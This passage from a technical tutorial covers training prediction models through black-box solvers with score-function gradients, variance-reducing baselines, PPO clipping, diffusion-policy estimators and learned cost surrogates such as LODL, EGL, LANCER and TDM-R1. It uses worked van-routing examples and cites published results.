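| Denoising steps | Sum over the steps | Whatever uses the final output |

Silvestri and colleagues add the noise to the predicted quantities, as in the two-route example. The solver still makes each decision, so every decision obeys the constraints built into the solver. A team can also change the solver without touching the training code. However, every predicted quantity gets noise, including the travel times of roads that no sensible route would use. When Silvestri and colleagues increased a knapsack problem from 50 to 200 items, regret stayed about the same but training took more passes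 through the data.

If there are only a few options, the model can choose among them directly. For the van, the model could output a number s and pick A with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The average cost is 20 + 10q, and the score with respect to s is 1 − q when the van takes A and −q when it takes B. This requires no solver or smoothing width. But a city has too many routes to list, so a policy that picks routes directly would have to learn to do what the route planner already does.

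Zhao and colleagues tested how much a solver helps when scheduling a power grid's output for the next 24 hours. A network that output the schedule directly reached a cost of 4.44, even though it did not have to respect the limit on how fast output may change from hour to hour. A network that passed a single forecast to a solver, and was trained on the resulting decisions, reached 4.32, and the best solver-based method reached 3.15. They trained the direct network by differentiating the known cost, so the result concerns the value of the solver rather than the policy gradient. They also expect a direct policy to need more data, since it doesn't use the problem's known structure.

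### Sampling words

A language model is already a policy. At each position it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one. (Strictly, it draws tokens, which may be parts of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it, so the log-probabilities add:

log p(text) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

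Suppose a model writes a three-word command whose words have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The command's probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −2.41. If the command fails four more tests than the average attempt, the estimator multiplies the gradient of each word's log-probability by 4, and gradient descent makes every word less likely, including any that were right. Over many attempts, the words that occur more often in successful commands gain probability.

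We can exchange the gradient and the integral here because a fixed maximum length allows only finitely many texts. The integral is therefore a finite sum, and the gradient of a finite sum is the sum of the gradients. Many systems adjust the word probabilities before sampling, for example by raising a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely words more common. The log-probabilities in the loss must then come from the adjusted distribution, because the words were drawn from it.

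When the cost is a person's judgement, a learned reward model often replaces the person, which raises the problems of learned surrogates discussed later.

Some language models generate text differently, by starting from a noisy sequence and revising all positions over several rounds. The simple sum no longer applies. Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, use the fact that these networks learn ratios of probabilities, s(x)_y = p(y)/p(x), for pairs of texts x and y. Because the score averages to zero over all texts,

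∇log p(x) = −(sum over all y of p(y) ∇log s(x)_y)

so the score of a sampled text can be written in terms of the ratios. The formula sums over every possible text, however, while in practice the network supplies ratios only for texts that differ from the sampled one in a single word. Their method accepts rewards with no derivative. An earlier method that they cite replaces the discrete draw with a smooth approximation, which only works if the reward itself is differentiable.

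### Sampling denoising steps

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in K steps. At each step a network computes a mean and the software draws the next, less noisy value around it:

a^(k−1) = μ_θ(a^k, k, s) + σ_k z^k

Here s is the input, z^k is fresh standard normal noise, and a^0 is the final output, such as a robot's next movement. Many paths can lead to the same a^0. The probability of a^0 is an integral over all of them, which is intractable in practice, so the score of the final output is unavailable.

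The probability of one particular path is easy, though, because it is a product of normal densities. One remedy is therefore to sample and score the whole path:

∇J ≈ C(a^0) × the sum over k of ∇log p_θ(a^(k−1) | a^k, s)

This works because the cost depends only on the path's last value, so averaging over paths gives the same J as averaging over outputs. Each σ_k must be positive, because a sampler that adds no noise has no densities to differentiate.

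DPPO (Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization), a robotics method, treats every denoising step as an action. In *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion model trained this way with an ordinary network on two simulated walking tasks, starting both from random parameters. The diffusion model learned more slowly and ended up performing worse, although diffusion models can represent more complex behaviour. Yang, Gao and colleagues suggest that treating every step as an action makes it harder to work out which action led to the reward.

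Their alternative draws all the noise first and treats it as part of the input. The denoising steps then become a fixed calculation that ordinary backpropagation can go through. The policy samples the action once, from a normal distribution centered on the result (or from a softmax, for discrete actions), so the log-probability is one simple term. The downstream cost remains a black box. This method beat DPPO on the walking tasks and roughly matched it on several robot-arm tasks. However, backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory for long chains.

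### Two estimators in Diffusion-DFL

Zhao and colleagues use a diffusion model to forecast uncertain quantities, such as tomorrow's hourly electricity demand. The model draws many possible demand curves, and the solver finds the schedule z* with the lowest average cost across them. Training therefore requires knowing how z* changes when the model's distribution shifts.

Without constraints, the average slope of the cost with respect to z is zero at z*. Implicit differentiation, as in the previous section, gives

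dz*/dθ = −H⁻¹ × ∇_θ E[∇_z f(ŷ, z*)]

where H is the average second derivative of the cost. With constraints, the KKT conditions play the same role. The last factor is the gradient of an average over the model's draws, and there are two ways to estimate it.

The reparameterised estimator writes each draw as a function of fixed noise and backpropagates through that function. For a normal distribution this is ŷ = μ + σε, so a small increase in μ shifts every draw by the same amount. For a diffusion model the function is the whole denoising chain, which can have 1,000 steps, and memory use grows with the number of steps. The quantity being averaged must also vary smoothly with the draw, so the estimator fails on the two-route problem for the same reason that simulator derivatives fail on a step function.

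The score-function estimator avoids backpropagating through the sampling chain, but it needs the gradient of log p for the final output, which a diffusion model cannot compute. Zhao and colleagues substitute the gradient of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on log p that diffusion models normally maximise in training. They take an output, add noise to it as in ordinary training, measure how well the network predicts that noise at a few steps, and weight the result by the output's effect on the decision. They sample the steps with non-uniform probabilities because uniform sampling made training diverge.

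They prove that the error from this substitution is at most √2 × B × √KL. KL measures how far the model's distribution over paths to a given output is from that of the noising process, and B caps the size of the gradient along any one path. The bound shrinks as the model fits better, but with no value for B it does not show how large the error could be.

On the power-scheduling task, the reparameterised version used 60.75 GB of GPU memory and reached a test cost of 3.15. The score-function version used 3.50 GB and reached 3.18 with 50 draws, and used 0.83 GB and reached 3.21 with 10 draws. The paper's introduction gives 0.13 GB for the score-function version, but the paper's chart shows that figure for the model trained for accuracy alone.

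| Forecasting model and training | Scheduling cost | Portfolio return |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, trained for accuracy | 41.24 | 0.04% |
| Single forecast, trained on decisions | 4.32 | 0.07% |
| Normal distribution, reparameterised | 3.72 | 0.08% |
| Normal distribution, score function | 4.09 | 0.14% |
| Diffusion, trained for accuracy | 7.90 | 0.13% |
| Diffusion, reparameterised | 3.15 | 4.17% |
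| Diffusion, score function | 3.17 | 3.98% |

For diffusion models, the results of the two estimators differed by no more than the variation between runs on both tasks. For the normal distribution, the score function did clearly worse on scheduling. There is little reason to use the score function with a normal distribution when the cost is smooth, because there is no long chain to backpropagate through.

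The scheduling results are more credible than the portfolio results. If the returns are daily averages, as the description suggests, 4% a day would multiply an investment thousands of times in a year. Zhao and colleagues also report a synthetic task with ten products, where their method reached an expected cost of 0.36. With their stated parameters, no decision can have an expected cost below about 0.93, so the 0.36 must come from a different setting or measure.

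Both versions still differentiate through the solver, so they need a smooth convex problem and a cost that is differentiable in the decision. The score function saves memory here but, unlike in Silvestri and colleagues' method, does not remove the need for a usable solver derivative.

### What to use once training ends

Silvestri and colleagues remove the noise at deployment and give the solver only the mean. If the noise stayed on, a model trained to a mean of 24 with a width of 2 would still send the van down route A about 2% of the time. Without the noise, the van always takes route B.

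Removing the noise does little harm to the decisions. The usual way to handle uncertainty is sample average approximation, which draws many scenarios and solves one large problem covering them all. Silvestri and colleagues compared their single prediction with this method, using up to 100 scenarios on a knapsack problem and up to 75 on a covering problem. More scenarios generally improved the decisions and lengthened the run time, but when the penalty for correcting mistakes was high, the scenario method's decisions remained worse. The test somewhat favoured the single prediction, because the scenario model assumed normally distributed data and the real data followed a Poisson distribution.

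Dropping the noise after training can also go wrong, because training minimised the average cost with noise, and the best mean with noise may not be the best one without it. Suppose the cost is 10 when the prediction lies between 20 and 21, 20 when it is lower and 30 when it is higher. With σ = 2, a mean of 20.5 would put few draws in that range and many above it, so the average cost is lowest at a mean of about 17.7. Without noise, a prediction of 17.7 costs 20, while a prediction of 20.5 would cost 10. With σ = 0.2, a mean of 20.5 has an average cost of only 10.2, so training can settle there. This is a reason to let σ shrink during training, and to choose the final model by its validation cost without noise.

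Silvestri and colleagues warn that, even with perfect training, their approach is suboptimal when no single predicted value leads the solver to the best decision. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a factory chooses a quantity z between 0 and 2, and the cost is e^(−yz), where y is the profit per unit. The best choice is 2 for any positive y and 0 for any negative y. Now suppose that y is +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The average cost is 0.8e^(−z) + 0.2e^z, which is lowest at z = 0.69, where it equals 0.8. The average cost is 1 at z = 0 and 1.59 at z = 2, so no single forecast of y can produce the best quantity.

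A single prediction of the averages is enough when the objective is linear and the constraints are known, so uncertainty alone does not cause this problem. A single prediction can also include a safety margin. In a production problem where overproduction and underproduction had different costs, Silvestri and colleagues' model learned to overpredict or underpredict according to those costs. Its relative regret was 116, compared with 211 for the model trained for accuracy.

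A team can check for the structural limit using inputs with several recorded or simulated outcomes. For each input, it finds the decision with the lowest average cost over those outcomes, then checks whether any prediction makes the solver return that decision. If there is often no such prediction, the team needs a model that supplies scenarios, like Zhao and colleagues', or one that outputs decisions directly.

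Replacing a random output with the average makes sense only when the average is also a sensible output. For example, a diffusion model may learn to steer a robot either left or right around an obstacle, but the average of the two movements hits the obstacle. Text has no average, and the closest equivalent is to always take the most likely next word, but the resulting text may have a higher cost than the sampled texts scored in training. For these models, it is safer to keep sampling after training, or to measure the cost of deterministic outputs before switching to them.

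## Reduce the noise and budget the cost evaluations

The score-function gradient is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true gradient. In the two-route example, the true gradient is −1.21, and the three raw-cost estimates in the previous section were −7.5, +7.5 and +15. The variance of a single estimate is about 173, a standard deviation of 13. Averaging more draws reduces the noise, but each draw requires a cost evaluation. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the gradient would take about 470 evaluations per training step.

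### Subtract a baseline

A baseline is a reference value b that we subtract from each cost, so the estimate becomes (C − b)∇log p. This leaves the average estimate unchanged as long as b does not depend on the draw, because the score averages to zero, as the previous section showed. The baseline may depend on the input (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*), so a long trip can have a higher baseline than a short one.

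The variance is a quadratic function of b, and *Collective is different* (2025) gives the constant that minimises it, where s is the score:

b* = E[C‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is an average of the costs that gives more weight to draws far from the mean. In the example it is 25.99, below the mean cost of 28.41, because the draws that lead to the faster route are far from the mean. Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² × E‖s‖² to the variance, or (b − 25.99)²/4 in the example.

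| Baseline | Estimates for draws of 17, 19 and 21 | Variance | Draws for a standard error of half the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.5, +7.5, +15 | 173 | 470 |
| 20 (same as using regret) | −2.5, +2.5, 0 | 13.5 | 37 |
| 28.41 (mean cost) | −0.4, +0.4, −6.3 | 6.0 | 16 |
| 25.99 (best constant) | −1.0, +1.0, −4.5 | 4.5 | 12 |

With either of the last two baselines, the draw of 21 finally pushes the mean upwards, towards the predictions that give the faster route.

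The mean cost is usually a good baseline, but Mohamed and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee lower variance. Suppose, with the same width of 2, a draw costs 10 if it lands within half a standard deviation of the distribution's mean and nothing otherwise. The best constant baseline is about 0.3, and subtracting the mean cost of 3.8 instead raises the variance from 0.8, with no baseline, to 3.8. The problem fades when a model predicts many quantities, because ‖s‖² is then nearly the same for every draw and the best constant approaches the mean cost.

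### Estimate the baseline from the batch

The mean cost isn't known in advance, so training code estimates it from the current batch. If the average of N costs includes the draw's own cost, the baseline depends slightly on the draw, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N without changing its direction. A leave-one-out baseline averages only the other draws' costs and avoids this shrinkage.

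Silvestri and colleagues standardise the regret within each batch, which also rescales it. On a 50-item knapsack problem this clearly sped up convergence. The formula they print is

(R − mean) / (σ² + 10⁻⁸)

where σ describes the spread of the regrets in the batch and the small constant prevents division by zero. The usual form divides by the standard deviation σ, not by σ². The difference matters because dividing by the standard deviation gives a number without units. With σ², changing the cost from minutes to seconds would make every gradient 60 times smaller. The gradients would also grow as the spread of the regrets fell during training. Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales its steps and hides much of this, but the usual form is safer.

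A batch average is a poor baseline when the inputs differ a lot. If one trip takes 20 minutes and another 90, subtracting their average of 55 makes every draw on the short trip look good. Regret avoids this problem by subtracting each trip's own best time. When hindsight costs aren't available, the baseline can be the cost of the decision the solver makes from the mean prediction, which takes one extra evaluation per example. A learned critic, which is a model that predicts the cost, can also supply the baseline and is covered later with the other hybrid methods.

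### One draw from many examples

Silvestri and colleagues also varied S, the number of draws per training example. More draws meant fewer passes through the data, but S = 1 needed the fewest solver calls in total. A simple variance calculation suggests why. Part of the noise in a batch comes from the random draws and part from the choice of examples, since different examples have different true gradients. With N evaluations per step, the variance is

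(S × variance between examples + variance within examples) / N

Drawing several times from one example reduces only the second kind of noise, while a new example reduces both.

Drawing several samples per example is more attractive when the samples also supply the baseline. Group-relative methods, now common for language models, sample several texts for the same prompt and score each against the others. Silvestri and colleagues expect a larger S to be worthwhile when the gradient is very noisy and the solver is fast.

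They tested batch sizes from 2 to 512 on the same knapsack problem, and 32 gave the best balance of regret and solver calls. Larger batches needed more solver calls to converge because each pass through the data contains fewer training steps. If the learning rate was the same for every batch size, the test was somewhat unfair to large batches, whose less noisy gradients allow bigger steps. Very small batches also cause a problem with standardisation, because with two examples the standardised regrets are always +1 and −1, whether the original regrets differed by a second or an hour.

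### Choose the smoothing width

The width affects the noise even more than the baseline does. With the best constant baseline, the two-route problem at a mean of 18 needs more than 120,000 draws per step at a width of 0.5, about 12 at a width of 2, and about 3 at a width of 8. However, a large width makes the average cost a worse guide to the cost without noise.

A reasonable starting width is the distance over which the decision changes. In the example, the slope is steepest when the width is 2 minutes, the distance from the prediction to the switching point. The earlier test of raising one predicted number by 0.1%, 1% and 10% roughly estimates this distance.

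The width can then be trained. Silvestri and colleagues compared several fixed widths with a trainable one, which generally gave the best balance of regret and training time.

### More predictions, more noise

*Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that the noise grows with the number of predictions because the same cost multiplies every prediction's score. If the van's model also predicts times for roads that neither route uses, the true gradient for each of those predictions is zero, but its estimate has a variance of 3.3 with the mean-cost baseline. Fifty such roads bring the total variance back up to about 173, the same as for one road without a baseline.

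Silvestri and colleagues needed 83 passes through the data for knapsack problems with 50 items and 104 for problems with 75. SPO+, which does not use random draws, went from 40 to 52, a similar proportional increase, so noise is probably only part of the explanation at that size.

Benslimane and colleagues tested a harder setting, where the model gets one measured cost per decision and no second try. One version of their method used only the score-function gradient, with a baseline. They compared it with several alternatives, including a greedy method that fits a cost model to the measurements and picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost.

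| Task | Numbers to predict | Regret of score-function training relative to the greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 2 of 15 items | 15 | 42% lower |
| Shortest path | 40 | 9% lower |
| Pricing 20 products | 80 | 16% higher |
| Scheduling jobs by electricity price | 48 half-hourly prices | 2.5 times as high |

The tasks differ in more than size, so the table does not isolate the effect of dimension, but it shows that a baseline alone may not be enough when each evaluation is a real decision.

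### Start from a model trained for accuracy

Training for accuracy requires no cost evaluations if the true values are on record. It also moves predictions to where the policy gradient can work. If an untrained model predicts 5 minutes for route A, the switching point at 20 is 7.5 standard deviations away, and almost no draw will reach it. Squared error has a large gradient at 5 because the true time is 30. A team can therefore train on squared error until the validation error levels off, then switch to the policy gradient with a small learning rate.

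A gentler version keeps some of the prediction loss during decision-focused training. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients of both losses on an advertising problem. The two often conflicted, and the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. In the two-route example it is about 20 times larger at a prediction of 18, where the squared error has a gradient of −24 and the average cost has a gradient of −1.21. Adding the losses without reweighting them would therefore mostly train for accuracy.

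Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to length 1 and add them, with a weight α on the prediction gradient:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(t − 50))

where t counts passes through the data. The weight stays close to 1 until about pass 45 and is close to 0 after pass 55. They then rescale the result to the geometric mean of the two original lengths. On the advertising problem the normalised regret was 0.43 after training for accuracy, 0.16 after training on decisions alone and 0.10 with this mixture. On a weighted knapsack problem the values were 0.36, 0.33 and 0.20. Keeping α at 1 throughout worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from balancing the gradients more than from the schedule.

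These experiments used differentiable solvers, so they support the idea for policy gradients only indirectly. Scaling the gradient to length 1 is riskier with a score-function estimator, because a batch whose gradient is mostly noise gets the same weight as a clean one. Averaging the gradient over several batches before scaling would reduce this risk.

Silvestri and colleagues found another way to get more from each evaluation when the objective is linear. They add a term to the regret that measures how much worse the best decision looks than the chosen one under the predicted costs. For the van, a draw of 17 now scores 10 + 3 = 13 and a draw of 19 scores 10 + 1 = 11, so the draw closer to the right decision has the lower loss. The change cut training from 150 passes to 83, with about the same regret. But it needs the best decision for every example, and a team that has those can usually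 use SPO+, which reached a lower regret in 40 passes.

### Limit the size of each step

A noisy estimate combined with a large step can move the model to a place where later draws are uninformative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reduces this risk by limiting how much any one draw can change the policy. Let A = b − C be the amount by which a draw beat the baseline, and r the draw's probability density under the current policy divided by its density when it was sampled. In the form that *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes out, training maximises the average of

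min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where clip(r) keeps r within a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. At the start r is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

With the baseline of 25.99, the draw of 21 has A = 5.99. Raising the mean makes this draw more likely, until r reaches 1.2 at a mean of 18.25 and the draw has no further effect. The bad draw of 17 also pushes the mean up, until r falls to 0.8 at a mean of 18.67. If other draws have moved the policy the wrong way for a given draw, the minimum is the unclipped term and that draw keeps correcting the policy.

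Clipping also reduces the number of cost evaluations needed. Because r adjusts for the change in the policy since sampling, one batch of measured costs can be used for several training steps. r can still leave the clipping range, since other draws may keep moving the mean, so it helps to log r and sample a fresh batch when it drifts.

### When training stalls or settles on the wrong answer

If the validation cost doesn't change at all, the width may be too small. At a width of 0.5, only one draw in 32,000 sends the van down route B. The gradient estimates can still look normal, because costs differ between training examples even when no draw changes any decision, and those differences add noise to the estimates. You can check for this by drawing 20 outputs for each of a few inputs and counting how many lead to a different decision from the mean prediction. If almost none do, the width should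 be increased.

A width that is too large is harder to spot, because training converges smoothly to the wrong place. The previous section gave an example where the cost is 10 for predictions between 20 and 21, 20 below that range and 30 above it. The best mean under noise works out to

20.5 − 0.69σ²

which is 17.7 at a width of 2, 19.8 at a width of 1 and 20.3 at a width of 0.5. At 17.7 the model's own decision costs 20, while about 8% of the draws cost 10. Draws that keep beating the mean prediction on the same inputs, without the mean moving towards them, are the warning sign. The remedy is to reduce the width gradually. Going straight from 2 to 0.2 would leave the good range 11 standard deviations away, and training would stall again.

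Policies that choose among discrete options can also collapse to producing almost always the same output. For the earlier policy that picks route A with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient of the average cost is 10q(1 − q). If a few misleading early updates push s to 10, the policy tries the faster route B once in 22,000 draws and the gradient is 0.0005. The logs then show nearly identical outputs and a constant cost.

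Zhao, Zhang and Wang tested estimators on a language model that chose tools for an AI agent. Only one to three of the 256 tool combinations worked for each task, and training with the noisier estimators could collapse to policies that rarely produced a success to learn from.

*Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems* (Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for models that sample solutions directly. It identifies two obstacles: the best parameters lie at infinity, because the sampler can always improve by concentrating further, and the gradient vanishes as it concentrates.

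The first remedy adds an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over several outputs. In the van's case it changes the gradient to q(1 − q)(10 + λs), where λ is the weight of the term. The best s is now finite, at −10/λ, but the gradient still contains the small factor q(1 − q). The second remedy therefore mixes in a copy of the policy with its parameters scaled down, which stays close to random choice. If 10% of the draws come from a copy that uses 0.1s, the gradient at s = 10 rises from 0.0005 to 0.02, and about 2.7% of the draws are route B.

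They tested both remedies together on 100 random graphs with 15 nodes, where the task was to split the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Plain training found the best split for about 65 of the graphs. The modified version, whose entropy weight started at 10 and halved every 60 steps, found it for all 100. These problems are small enough to compute the probability of every split, so poor sampling did not cause the failures of plain training. They also prove that their modified loss has no bad stopping points for several classes of problem. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and sampling from their models may be slow for hard problems.

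Some policies get stuck because of how they are built. Caramanis and colleagues show that if a model assigns each node to a group independently, gradient descent can get trapped at any split that moving a single node would not improve. For example, suppose two vans have a total cost of 10 if both take a new road, 20 if both take the old one, and 30 if they split up. If they choose the new road independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the derivative of the average cost with respect to p₁ is 10 − 30p₂. When both probabilities start below one third, descent lowers them to zero and the cost settles at 20. More draws or a better baseline would not help, because this happens even with the exact gradient.

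If the second van's choice can depend on the first van's, training can escape the local optimum because the second van can learn to follow the first onto the new road. Independent noise on each predicted quantity can cause a similar problem when a better decision requires two predictions to change together. The simplest test is to train from several random starting points. If the runs settle at clearly different costs while their outputs still vary, poor local optima are the likely cause, and keeping the run with the lowest validation cost is an easy first remedy.

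## Build a learned cost surrogate

Policy-gradient training uses each measured cost for one training step, or a few with PPO, and then discards it because the updated model no longer samples from the same distribution. This is slow when each measurement takes a minute of solver time. With a learned cost surrogate, the training code keeps the measured costs, fits a differentiable model to them, and trains the main model by backpropagating through the fitted model.

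A surrogate S(ŷ) estimates the cost directly from the model's output, so its derivative dS/dŷ replaces d(cost)/dz × dz/dŷ in the chain rule, which was usually zero. The solver is then needed only to produce data for fitting the surrogate.

### The training loop

1. Train the main model for accuracy, if the true values are on record, so that its outputs are realistic.
2. Take its outputs, add some noise, run the solver on each and measure the cost. Store each output with its cost and the true values, or with the input features if nobody recorded the true values.
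3. Fit the surrogate to the stored records.
4. Freeze the surrogate. Feed it the main model's outputs, backpropagate the estimated cost into the main model, and take a small number of steps.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model, add the new records to the old ones, and refit.
6. After each round, measure the real cost on validation data, and keep the model with the lowest.

The surrogate's parameters must stay fixed in step 4. Otherwise, gradient descent can reduce the loss by changing the surrogate to predict lower costs, without improving any decision.

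A surrogate can also fit the real cost so closely that it has the same zero slopes. In the two-route example, the regret is 10 minutes when the predicted time for route A is below 20 and zero when it is above. A flexible network that reproduces this step exactly has a slope of zero at 18. Most designs therefore restrict the surrogate to a smooth shape. Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, instead smooth the data by replacing each measured regret with an average over normally distributed noise around the prediction. They estimate this average by reweighting stored regrets.

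Refitting the surrogate can take little compute. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes two recipes from derivative-free optimisation, which searches for the best input using function values alone. One trains the network for five passes through the data at first and one pass at each later refit. The other starts each fit from the previous parameters and keeps at most 10(n + 1) points for a problem with n inputs, dropping the oldest first.

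*Learning While Searching* (2026) uses one simulator call per step. A network proposes a design that should produce a target response, and the simulator returns the real response. The surrogate first trains on this design-response pair, which corrects it where the network is searching. The network then updates through the corrected surrogate, and the pair is stored. The surrogate predicts the simulator's response, and a known formula compares the response with the target.

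### LODL: a separate loss for each training example

*Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* introduced locally optimized decision losses (LODL) in 2022. For each training example, the method draws K candidate predictions by adding normal noise to the true values, runs the solver on each, and fits a small convex loss to the K regrets by least squares. The main model then trains on the fitted losses with no further solver calls.

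The simplest loss is a weighted squared error, with one weight w for each predicted quantity:

loss = sum over l of w_l (ŷ_l − y_l)²

For the van, only the time for route A is predicted, and its true value is 30. The table shows six candidate predictions, their regrets, and two fitted losses.

| Predicted time for A | Real regret | Weighted squared error | Directed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
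| 18 | 10 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 22 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 26 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 34 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 38 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

The least-squares weight is 0.042. The fit is rough, but its slope at 18 is −1.01, close to the −1.21 that smoothing with a width of 2 gave earlier. The surrogate also needs no random draws during training. The directed version fits one weight for underestimates and another for overestimates, so it can learn that overestimating route A does no harm. If all six candidates had been above 20, every regret would have been zero and the fit would have contained no information about the decision.

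A weighted squared error treats each prediction separately, but decisions often depend on several predictions together. The quadratic form of LODL allows for this:

loss = (ŷ − y)ᵀ H (ŷ − y), with H = LᵀL

Writing H as LᵀL makes the loss convex and never negative, whatever numbers L contains. Suppose the van's model predicts the times of both routes, with errors e_A and e_B. The planner's choice depends only on the difference between the two predictions. With L = √w × (1, −1), the loss becomes w(e_A − e_B)², so adding five minutes to both predictions doesn't change it. The directed quadratic form chooses among four versions of L according to the signs of the two errors.

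LODL needs K solver calls per training example, while training on the decisions directly needs at least one per example in every training step. In the timing experiment, K was 5,000 and the main model trained for 500 steps, so LODL made about ten times as many solver calls. It was still faster with more than 20 processor cores because its calls are independent and can run in parallel. Several models can also share the fitted losses, and with five to ten models the time per model approached that of ordinary training for accuracy.

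The method draws its candidates near the true values, so it assumes that the main model's predictions will also be close to them. A model too simple for the data may never get that close.

### EGL: sharing data between examples

LODL fits each loss from scratch, so a measurement from one trip does not help with another. For each training example, its directed quadratic loss can need a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of predictions. *Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) introduced efficient global losses (EGL) to pool measurements across examples.

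In EGL, a neural network maps the features x of a predicted quantity, such as a road's length and the weather, to that quantity's weight w(x). For the quadratic form, it maps the features of each pair of predictions to an entry of L. All training examples help fit this one network. The loss keeps its convex form, so it is lowest at the true values whatever weights the network produces.

Sharing also fixes a statistical problem. Under a weighted squared error, the best prediction for inputs with features x is

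E[w × y | x] / E[w | x]

If the weight depends only on x, it cancels, and the optimal prediction is the average E[y | x], which also minimises average regret when the objective is linear. LODL's weights differ between examples with the same features, so they don't cancel, and this can move the optimum away from E[y | x]. The cancellation assumes the main model can represent any relation between x and y. If it can't, even weights that depend only on x affect where its errors fall.

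Shah and colleagues also changed where the candidates come from. The surrogate should be accurate for the predictions the main model will make, but it must be built before that model can train. They therefore train between one and ten models on squared error and use predictions saved at regular intervals during training as candidates. High learning rates and many models worked best because they produced more varied candidates.

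In an advertising problem, Shah and colleagues compared the time needed to learn losses of similar quality:

| Step | LODL, 2,048 samples per example | EGL, 32 samples per example |
|---|---|---|
| Draw candidates | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Run the solver | 10,377 s | 200 s |
| Fit the losses | 54 s | 446 s |
| Total | 10,431 s | 647 s |

EGL spent more time on fitting than on the solver, so further savings in solver calls would have made little difference to the total.

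### LANCER: fitting and training in turns

LODL and EGL fit the loss once and leave it fixed. Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Landscape Surrogate*, refit it as the main model improves. Their surrogate, LANCER, is a neural network M(ŷ, y) that estimates the cost of the decision that prediction ŷ leads to when the true values are y. Each round has two steps:

1. Run the main model on every training example, call the solver once for each prediction, and add the predictions, true values and costs to the data set. Fit M to the whole data set.
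2. Freeze M and train the main model to minimise M(ŷ, y).

In the shortest-path experiments, M had two hidden layers of 200 units, and training ran for ten rounds with at most ten updates of each network per round. With 1,000 training examples, this requires about 10,000 solver calls. M only needs to be accurate near the final model's predictions, and each round adds data closer to that region.

M is an ordinary neural network, so it can represent costs that a quadratic cannot, but it may also have local minima that the real cost lacks. *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) aims for a compromise by using one locally convex network for all examples.

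Zharmagambetov and colleagues also reused a surrogate on new problems. The task was to find the route most likely to meet a deadline when travel times are random. They trained M on 200 such problems, with a description of each problem as an extra input. They could then optimise new problems through M alone, which cut the run time from about 61 seconds to 3 with almost no loss of quality.

### Surrogate rewards for fast image generators

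Distillation trains a copy of a diffusion model to generate images in only a few denoising steps. Developers may want to train this faster model on a score with no derivative, such as whether the image shows the requested number of objects. Two groups explain why policy gradients work badly for this task, even though they seem suited to it.

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, point out that the second of two steps usually adds no noise, so it has no log-probability and the policy gradient trains only the first step. A slight change in the half-finished image from that first step can also change the final score drastically, which makes the gradient estimates noisy.

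Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a different reason in *TDM-R1*. Reinforcement learning methods for ordinary diffusion models usually amount to training with a denoising loss that gives better-scoring images more weight. This loss is a squared error, so it pulls the output towards the average of all images that fit the noisy input. A model with dozens of steps can sharpen that average in later steps, but a four-step model has little chance to, so its images come out blurry.

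TDM-R1 learns a surrogate reward instead. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt and score them with the real reward.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Train the surrogate to rate the above-average images higher than the rest, with more weight on images far from the average.
4. Update the generator by backpropagating through the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the distribution of the original diffusion model.

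If one image in a group of four scores 1 and the others 0, the good image gets a weight of 1.73 and the others 0.58 each. The surrogate's loss is log(1 + exp(R⁻ − R⁺)), where R⁺ is the weighted sum of its ratings for the good images and R⁻ is the weighted sum for the others. The surrogate therefore learns which images are better than others, whereas LANCER's surrogate learns the cost itself.

The surrogate also has to score half-finished images, because the generator needs a gradient at every step. Since the steps add no noise, each half-finished image leads to exactly one final image, and the final image's score is also the right score for every stage before it. With random steps, the same half-finished image could lead to either good or bad results.

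This training raised the four-step model's score on GenEval from 0.61 to 0.92. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. The original model, which runs its network 80 times per image, scored 0.63. The training reward also came from GenEval, but scores on five separate measures of image quality and appeal did not fall. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the original model's score to between 0.95 and 0.97, so a surrogate is not necessary when slow generation is acceptable.

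Luo and colleagues also tried a reward model trained beforehand and then frozen. The continually refitted surrogate improved the generator faster and to a higher final level. They suggest that the frozen model did worse because it had learned from images unlike those the fast generator produces.

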